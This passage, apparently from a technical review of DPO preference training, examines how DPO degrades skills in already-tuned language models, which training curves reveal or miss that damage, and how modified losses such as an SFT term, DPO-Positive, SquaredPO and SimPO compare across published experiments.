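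Accuracy was nearly the same in all three runs, and the most damaged model had the largest margin. Tang concludes that a positive chosen reward was the most useful sign of a good checkpoint. However, the margin ranks these three runs in the same order as the chosen reward if a larger margin is treated as worse. The chosen reward has the advantage of a natural threshold at zero. The first two runs differ only in length, so the table also fits the simpler explanation that longer training did more damage.

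The drop on banking was small in absolute terms. The model scored only 0.058 before DPO, so a fall to 0.01 means about five fewer successes in 97 tasks. The best run raised the average over all tasks from 0.338 to 0.355, but the preference pairs came from the same tasks as the test. Tang studied only one model and reports no error bars.

A falling probability for the chosen answer may also be a better sign of harm in tool calls than in chat, where displacement is more often benign. Usually only a few calls are correct at each step, so probability lost by a correct call is likely to go to a wrong one. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar argument about reasoning, where answers are right or wrong and a relative preference isn't enough. In its DPO runs, the chosen reward stopped growing late in training while the rejected reward dropped sharply. This pattern doesn't establish that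 accuracy suffers, and DPO improved mathematics performance in Olmo 3 and in Xie and colleagues' Qwen model.

### Damage without a fall

A model can be harmed even when the probability of the chosen answers stays steady. In Yuan's study of company filings, the SFT term kept the chosen answers' average log-probability per token within about 0.07 of its starting value throughout training, but the model still lost 30 points on routing.

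Even the sign of the chosen reward depended on how Yuan measured it. It ended at +0.05 with the compressed weights used in training and −0.03 with the uncompressed ones. Requiring a positive value would mean accepting the trained weights in one case and rejecting them in the other. Tang's best run, at +0.03, also used compressed weights in training, so its sign may not be reliable either.

Yuan also measured the probability of the correct answers to the test questions themselves, using the uncompressed weights:

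| Task | Change in the correct answer's log-probability, per token | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Tool calls | −1.04 | −3.52 |
| Routing | −1.47 | −30.16 |

The tasks are in the same order in both columns, but the changes aren't proportional. The correct answer's log-probability fell 1.4 times as much in routing as in tool calls, while accuracy fell almost nine times as much. Yuan suggests that the fixed structure of a tool call protects it. Of the 45 errors that training introduced in tool calls, 35 were wrong company tickers, which the model had to write as free text. For extraction, Yuan compared the correct answers with wrong ones that named another company or filing section. The log-probability of the wrong answers fell two to three and a half times as much, so the correct ones remained more likely.

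A small fall in the chosen answer's probability can also accompany a large change in the model's behaviour. The divergence in the first derivation averages over the reference model's answers, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's. Suppose training moves 10% of the probability to a bizarre answer that originally had a probability of 10⁻¹², and every other answer shrinks in proportion. The log-probability of each normal answer falls by only 0.1, yet one sampled answer in ten is now bizarre. The first divergence is also about 0.1, while the RLHF divergence is 2.4.

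A large fall can also be harmless, as in Razin and colleagues' filtered run, where refusals rose.

### A middling probability worked best in two tuned models

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied this question in the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R, which had already been instruction-tuned. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss related to SLiC, using six settings for each method. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs that included code, safety and tool use. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

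The best chat results came when the chosen answers had a moderate probability. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the results about 25% better than a straight line. Wider probability gaps between chosen and rejected answers didn't reliably help, and with DPO and IPO, very wide gaps accompanied worse answers after about 1,000 steps.

On two sets of trivia-style questions testing factual recall, however, models that gave the chosen answers a higher probability scored better. The result was similar when GPT-4o judged the answers, so strict text matching doesn't explain it. A fall in the chosen answers' probability can therefore accompany better chat and worse recall in the same model.

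Shi and colleagues propose two other warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a reversal in their entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them. With DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first, as tokens in the chosen answers became less dominant, and then fell as probability became concentrated on other tokens. The turning point often coincided with the peak in chat quality. The second sign, which appeared with the hinge loss, is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random.

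The team saw these signs with both datasets but didn't test a stopping rule fixed in advance. It also used learning rates five to ten times the rate in the original DPO experiments.

### Does the model rank the pairs correctly?

Another possible check is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Training logs normally report implicit-reward accuracy instead, which is the share of pairs in which the gap has moved in the chosen answer's favour since the run began. A pair can therefore count as correct while the rejected answer is still more probable, for example when its lead in log-probability has shrunk from 20 to 5.

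*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports ranking accuracies below 60% for most preference-trained models on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and two DPO models ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly. Length is part of the reason, since people often prefer longer answers, which tend to have lower total log-probabilities. Averaging log-probabilities per token raised the figures to 53–54%.

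The paper also calculates how well each model would rank the pairs if it had reached the optimum of the DPO or RLHF objective. For whole answers, the median ranking accuracy over a range of β values was 93–99%. This probably overstates how far the models fall short of the optimum, because where raters were unanimous, the calculation assumes near-certain preferences, which push the optimum far towards the chosen answer.

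The team then trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's preference data. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model ranked wrongly. Most corrections came only after the model had begun to overfit. *FocalPO* (2025) treats this as a reason to concentrate training on pairs the model already ranks correctly, while HyPO trains harder on the wrongly ranked ones.

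Poor rankings don't necessarily mean poor answers. In the Pythia model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Liu and colleagues' low-β runs also ended with the best rankings but the worst answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* explicitly doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

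### Reading the training curves

Each of the usual curves can reveal certain faults, but all of them can look healthy while a model gets worse.

| Curve | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A run that isn't learning or has become unstable | Worse answers while the loss still falls |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | Pairs with no preference the model can learn, if held-out accuracy stays near 50% | Pairs in which the rejected answer is still more likely |
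| Reward margin | How far training has gone, for runs with the same data and β | Probability moving to bad answers outside the pairs |
| Chosen log-probability | Whether the margin grew because both answers became less likely | Damage to skills the pairs don't cover |

Held-out loss can reach its lowest point before or after the model performs best. In the Pythia run, it was still falling when the win rate began to drop. In the SFT runs of *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), evaluation loss was lowest near step 600, but two versions of the model performed best at step 1,396. For its DPO runs, the team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose among them by accuracy on development tasks.

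Margins are hard to compare between runs with different β values. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) varied β in three families of 7B models and found a correlation of −0.91 between the margin and logic performance in Llama 2. Choosing the Llama 2 run with the largest margin would therefore have favoured weaker reasoning. But the margin is β times the log-ratio gap, so part of the correlation may reflect β itself.

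A developer needs to know where the chosen answers came from to interpret changes in their log-probability. A moderate fall is expected if the reference model was trained on those answers, and a rise followed by a fall is normal for on-policy pairs. A fall is more suspicious if the answers came from elsewhere. More training is unlikely to reverse the fall. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first training pass kept losing it over the next three.

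None of these curves shows where the lost probability went. To find out, a developer has to sample answers from the trained model and read or score them, as Razin and colleagues did in their refusal experiment.

The first derivation also suggests a low-compute check on skills outside the preference data. Before training, the developer can save the tuned model's own answers to arithmetic problems, harmful requests and other prompts that matter, and then track their average log-probability during the run. The fall in that average estimates the divergence on those prompts, without generating new text at each checkpoint. A large fall shows that behaviour has changed, but only a proper test of the skill can show whether the answers are worse. The test is still needed after a small fall, because a few very bad new answers hardly affect the average.

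## Do modified losses protect tuned models better than vanilla DPO?

In most of the five explanations, some feature of the DPO loss causes the damage, so researchers have tried to modify the loss. Some modified losses raise the chosen answer's probability or limit how far it can fall, and others change how answer length counts. Several prevent a particular kind of damage, but none has reliably protected skills that the preference pairs don't cover. In the largest controlled comparison, none of 19 alternatives significantly beat vanilla DPO.

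### Adding an SFT term

The most common repair adds supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, with a weight of α:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for adding an SFT term to the DPO loss. A model's implicit reward can overrate answers that the data hardly cover, and training then moves probability to those answers and away from good chosen ones. The SFT term counters this by raising the probability of the chosen answers. In two series of chat models, the modified loss won more head-to-head comparisons than DPO.

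The difficulty lies in choosing α. DPO pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with a strength of β times the pair's weight, and the SFT term adds α to that:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-u)+\alpha$$

Cho, Oh and colleagues point out in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) that the DPO part shrinks as the margin $u$ grows, while the SFT part stays constant. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT part is 20 times as strong as the DPO part at the start and over 200 times as strong at a margin of 3. But if the program divides the SFT term by the answer's length, α = 1 adds only 0.0035 for a 284-token answer, less than a tenth of the DPO part's initial 0.05. Published values of α are therefore hard to compare.

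In an extreme test with 100 passes over a small sample of UltraFeedback, Cho and colleagues found that the SFT term drove the chosen answers' probability towards 100%. The model moved far from the reference model, as it did with vanilla DPO.

Results on chat quality are mixed. Im and colleagues measured win rates on the first version of AlpacaEval:

| | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B, SFT only |
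|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 93.2 | 90.0 | 58.2 |
| DPO | 94.7 | 91.7 | 79.6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 92.2 | 93.5 | 66.5 |

The SFT term helped one Instruct model and left the other slightly worse than it started, though both were already close to the maximum score. In the OLMo model, it removed more than half of DPO's gain.

The SFT term doesn't always preserve mathematical ability either. In Meng and colleagues' tests, ORPO, which has a built-in SFT term, raised the freshly fine-tuned Mistral's GSM8K score from 28.1 to 42.2 but lowered Mistral Instruct's from 40.5 to 36.9, a larger drop than with DPO.

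### Penalising a fall in the chosen answer

DPO-Positive, the remedy that Pal and colleagues proposed for pairs with a small edit distance, acts only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

Outcomes A and B in the earlier example have the same loss under DPO, but the penalty gives them different losses. In A the chosen answer's implicit reward is positive, so the loss stays at 0.20. In B that reward is −0.5, and with λ = 5 the penalty lowers the expression inside σ from 1.5 to −1. The loss rises to 1.31, and the upward push on the chosen answer becomes six times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one.

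A model can still lower this loss by suppressing the rejected answer further. If the chosen answer's log-probability stays at its value in B, the loss returns to 0.20 once the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 45 instead of 20. Cho and colleagues make the same criticism, and in their small simulation DPO-Positive failed to suppress some of the answers outside the pairs.

The Bounded-DPO loss limits how much the rejected answer can widen the log-ratio gap. It replaces the trained model's probability for that answer with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. If the two are weighted equally, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so making the rejected answer less likely can widen the gap by at most 0.69. Any further widening has to come from making the chosen answer more likely.

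Cho and colleagues compared the losses on Qwen2.5 base models that they had first fine-tuned on the chosen answers:

| | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO with an SFT term | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 0.5B model | 25.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| IFEval, 7B model | 72.7 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B model | 27.5 | 29.0 | 26.9 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO did best in all three rows, but each figure comes from a single run. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so sampling error alone is about 1.2 points for each GSM8K score. None of these models was already tuned, so the results are weak evidence that modified losses protect tuned models.

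Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each answer its own target. They add two squared terms to a DPO loss without β:

$$\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta}+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

An implicit reward divided by β is the change in the answer's log-probability. At β = 0.1, Cal-DPO therefore aims to raise the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and lower the rejected answer's by 5. IPO sets a target only for the gap between the two, so both can still fall. In Xiao and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers' implicit reward stayed positive with Cal-DPO but dropped below zero with DPO.

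### A loss that resists displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the distance measure in the RLHF objective and derives a new loss from it, whereas the repairs so far add something to the DPO loss. Let $\rho$ be an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The distance is the average of a function $f(\rho)$ over the reference model's answers, and the KL divergence is the case $f(\rho)=\rho\log\rho$. The derivation of DPO still works for other functions, as long as the slope of $f$ goes to minus infinity as $\rho$ approaches zero.

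The location of $f$'s minimum also matters. The paper proves that DPO's loss fits a second problem equally well, which penalises changes only in the stored answers' probabilities. If some unseen answer has a reward at least as high as theirs, every stored answer, including the chosen one, keeps at most 37% of its original probability in the best solution to this second problem. This is because $\rho\log\rho$ has its minimum at 0.37. A function with its minimum at 1 or above doesn't force this drop.

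The paper's choice is $f(\rho)=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$, which leads to the SquaredPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log\rho_w}{\rho_w}-\beta\,\frac{\log\rho_l}{\rho_l}\right)$$

Dividing by $\rho$ makes a fall in log-probability count for much more. At β = 0.01, a fall of 5 in the rejected answer's log-probability adds 0.05 to the margin in DPO and 7.4 in SquaredPO, so the pair's weight shrinks before the model has moved far. The same fall in the chosen answer reduces the SquaredPO margin by 7.4. But the loss can still improve while both answers become less likely. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 4 and the rejected one's by 5, the margin is 5.2. The paper therefore calls its condition necessary for preventing displacement but doesn't prove it sufficient.

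The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using LoRA and settings that suit DPO. GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model's summaries:

| Passes through the data | DPO, win rate | SquaredPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Repeated training with DPO made the summaries clearly worse, but repeated training with SquaredPO did not. However, SquaredPO's 51% win rate is hardly an improvement, so the method may have avoided harm mainly by changing the model less. After one pass, the two models also scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 (29.6 for DPO and 29.2 for SquaredPO).

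Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it throughout training with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. These shares vary by setting. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, they were 35.57% with DPO and 1.64% with SquaredPO. The published tests cover summaries and chat, not mathematics or refusals.

### Length normalisation and SimPO

SimPO, which has no reference model, combines a per-token reward with a target margin γ:

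$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The target margin γ keeps a pair's weight above one half until the chosen answer leads by γ/β per token. Meng and colleagues used β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so this lead is 0.56 per token.

In principle, SimPO should suit a tuned model, because any gap the model already has between the preferred and rejected answers counts towards the target. A pair with a gap of 1 per token starts with a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.50 in DPO, and a second run doesn't push the model to widen the gap by the same amount again. But SimPO can also move a model a long way, since the target gap of 0.56 per token adds up to 159 when both answers are 284 tokens long. Nothing in the loss ties the model to its starting point, so Meng and colleagues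 attribute SimPO's fairly small KL divergence to low learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models.

SimPO's chat scores depend heavily on length normalisation. Without it, Mistral Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 32.1 to 19.1, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Removing only the target margin lowered the score to 30.9. As the margin increased, the share of held-out pairs with correctly ordered rewards kept rising, but the chat score rose and then fell.

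Other developers keep the reference model and normalise DPO's loss by length. *Limite 1B* (November 2026), a report on a small language model, uses the same length-normalised loss as Olmo 3, also with a β of 5. It explains that a summed log-ratio grows with the number of tokens, so the margin between two responses of different lengths partly reflects that difference.

The evidence for length normalisation is less clear. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) weights some tokens more than others in the loss. Adding length normalisation to this method significantly lowered scores on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a judged test of multi-turn conversations. According to the paper, normalisation also reduces the effective β, so any comparison changes two things unless the developer adjusts β to match.

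### What developers have changed

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports two changes to DPO. Meta added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to preserve formatting and to keep the chosen answers' log-probability from falling. It also left the special formatting tokens, including the marker that ends an answer, out of the loss. With those tokens included, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesises that this happens because both answers contain the same markers, so the loss raises the probability of the same tokens in one answer and lowers it in the other.

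A year later, *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) adopted both changes and called the SFT term crucial for performance. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) used the term when training an already tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to judge other models' answers. It set α = 1 and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate in the original DPO experiments.

NVIDIA replaced the DPO loss for its final rounds of preference training. According to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the likelihood of both answers fell consistently under DPO, even when the chosen answers were of high quality. NVIDIA blamed DPO for ignoring how much better the chosen answer was, which led the model to "unlearn" good rejected answers. Its reward-aware loss instead fits the reward margin to the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers, so nearly equal answers get a small target.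 NVIDIA released the model after three successive rounds of this training, which shows that a developer can repeat preference training on a tuned model and still want to release the result, though not that vanilla DPO would have failed in those rounds.

In 2025 one developer added a length penalty to DPO and found that it shortened answers without improving overall performance. Vanilla DPO did better, especially on mathematics and code, perhaps because hard problems need long solutions. The same developer later ran an extra DPO stage to repair formatting, using pairs with identical reasoning but different formats. The developer masked everything except the format so that training couldn't penalise good reasoning in the rejected answers. The score on MATH rose from 80.2 to 80.6, and the score on Chinese university entrance questions from 57.1 to 63.7.

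Reports from late 2026 still use different losses. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) described DPO with ordinary summed log-probabilities and a β of 0.5 for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, a month before *Limite 1B* normalised by length. Developers choose a loss as part of a whole training recipe, so their choices are weak evidence of which loss causes less damage.

### Twenty losses on the same task

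*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) compared many of these losses under the same conditions. All runs started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which were already tuned. The pairs came from each model's own attempts at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. In the main comparison, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times each with vanilla DPO and 19 alternatives, then measured accuracy on GSM8K's test problems. The table shows the losses most relevant here.

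| Loss | Main difference from DPO | GSM8K | Compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | SFT term, no reference model | 53.9 | +4.1 |
| DPO-Positive | penalty when the chosen answer falls | 53.6 | +3.9 |
| IPO | fixed target for the gap | 52.4 | +2.6 |
| Cal-DPO | a target for each answer | 52.2 | +2.4 |
| DPO | – | 49.8 | – |
| SimPO | per-token average, no reference model | 38.2 | −11.5 |

The starting model scored 31.2, so every loss in the table improved the trained skill. Li corrected for 19 comparisons by requiring a p-value below 0.0026. ORPO (p = 0.013) and DPO-Positive (p = 0.019) missed that threshold, and only SimPO differed significantly from DPO. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains and that developers can safely use vanilla DPO.

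That conclusion is stronger than the statistics support. Li states that five runs are enough to detect a gain of one point, but scores varied by about 2 points between runs of the same loss, so a gain would have to be roughly 6 or 7 points to pass the corrected test reliably. The study rules out very large gains, but gains of 3 or 4 points remain possible.

The reported spread in accuracy is also hard to interpret because a software fault gave repeated runs the same order of data, and 12 of the 20 losses ended with identical final values in all five runs. After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods three times each. IPO averaged 52.2 and DPO 49.1, and IPO's worst run beat DPO's best.

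SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5. The difference changes how the loss behaves:

| Chosen answer's lead per token | Weight at β = 2.5, γ = 1.4 | Weight at β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
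| 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

With Li's settings, the weight hardly drops as the model learns a pair, so training resembles the unweighted method that broke down in the original DPO experiments. This comparison therefore doesn't show how SimPO performs at 1.5B with its recommended settings.

### The ranking reverses at 7B

With the same settings, SimPO came first among the methods that Li tested on the 7B model. The main score requires the answer in a set format, and a second score uses a more flexible rule for finding the number:

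| 7B model | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Li attributes the reversal to model size and partly to formatting. Under the flexible rule, DPO ranks first, 4 points ahead of SimPO, so SimPO's first place depends on how the program extracts the answers.

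The scoring rule matters even more for the 3B model. Before training, it scored 10.7% by the strict rule and 62.9% by the flexible one. One DPO run raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score to 42.9%. SFT and SimPO lowered the flexible score by about as much, to 44.3% and 40.6%. Li treats the 3B results as a formatting problem, but the 20-point drop could also mean that training damaged the model's arithmetic, in which case changing the loss did not prevent the damage.

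Li found little change in the average score on three general benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande (a test of common sense). For the 7B model, the average fell from 68.9 to 68.7 with DPO and to 68.4 with SimPO. At 1.5B, no method Li tested changed it by more than 0.3 points. This is reassuring about knowledge and common sense, but tuned models had lost most on other tests. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, ARC and HellaSwag scores rose even in the Llama model whose GSM8K score fell sharply.

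The design limits what the comparison can show about damage. Li made the preference pairs for the same task as the main test, GSM8K, so the study could not detect a fall in GSM8K scores caused by training on general chat. All the 7B runs used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. The study covers one family of models and did not measure safety, chat quality or instruction following.

The loss does seem to matter for chat. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) compared five losses without length normalisation. On Mistral Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 20.3 with DPO to 33.7 with the paper's own method. On Llama 3 Instruct, they ranged from 40.2 to 44.4. But Meng and colleagues had measured 26.8 for Mistral Instruct after DPO. SimPO without length normalisation scored 19.1 in their tests and 30.5 in the newer paper. Differences between laboratories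 can therefore be as large as the gains that researchers attribute to a new loss.

### Why an SFT term helps in some runs and not others

Li's result seems to conflict with experiments where an SFT term clearly helped. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding the term stopped refusals from collapsing, and when Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO, Llama 3 recovered much of the mathematical ability it had lost. The results differ partly because Li measured how well each loss teaches a skill, while the other experiments measured whether a model keeps a skill it already has, and a loss can help with keeping skills without being any better at teaching them.

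The content of the chosen answers could also reconcile the results. An SFT term trains the model to reproduce these answers, so it directly reinforces only the behaviour they show. Razin and colleagues' chosen answers were mostly refusals, the behaviour at risk. In Yuan's study they were mainly long analyses of company filings, and none involved routing, the skill that suffered most.

Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 runs are an intermediate case. The model had written its own chosen answers, so the SFT term trained it on text close to what it already produced. That tends to keep a model near its starting point on similar prompts, which would explain why it did better at mathematics but gained less in chat.

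When another model wrote the chosen answers, the SFT term pulls the tuned model towards that model's writing, which can itself be harmful. For example, SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers harmed Ettinger and colleagues' checkpoint, and adding an SFT term with a large α would have made their successful DPO run more like that training.

Filtering changes the preference pairs rather than the loss. In the refusal experiment, it mostly removed pairs without a useful contrast. Pairs for mathematics usually set a correct solution against an incorrect one. If Li's pairs did too, their contrast was clearer, and there was less damage for a better loss to prevent.
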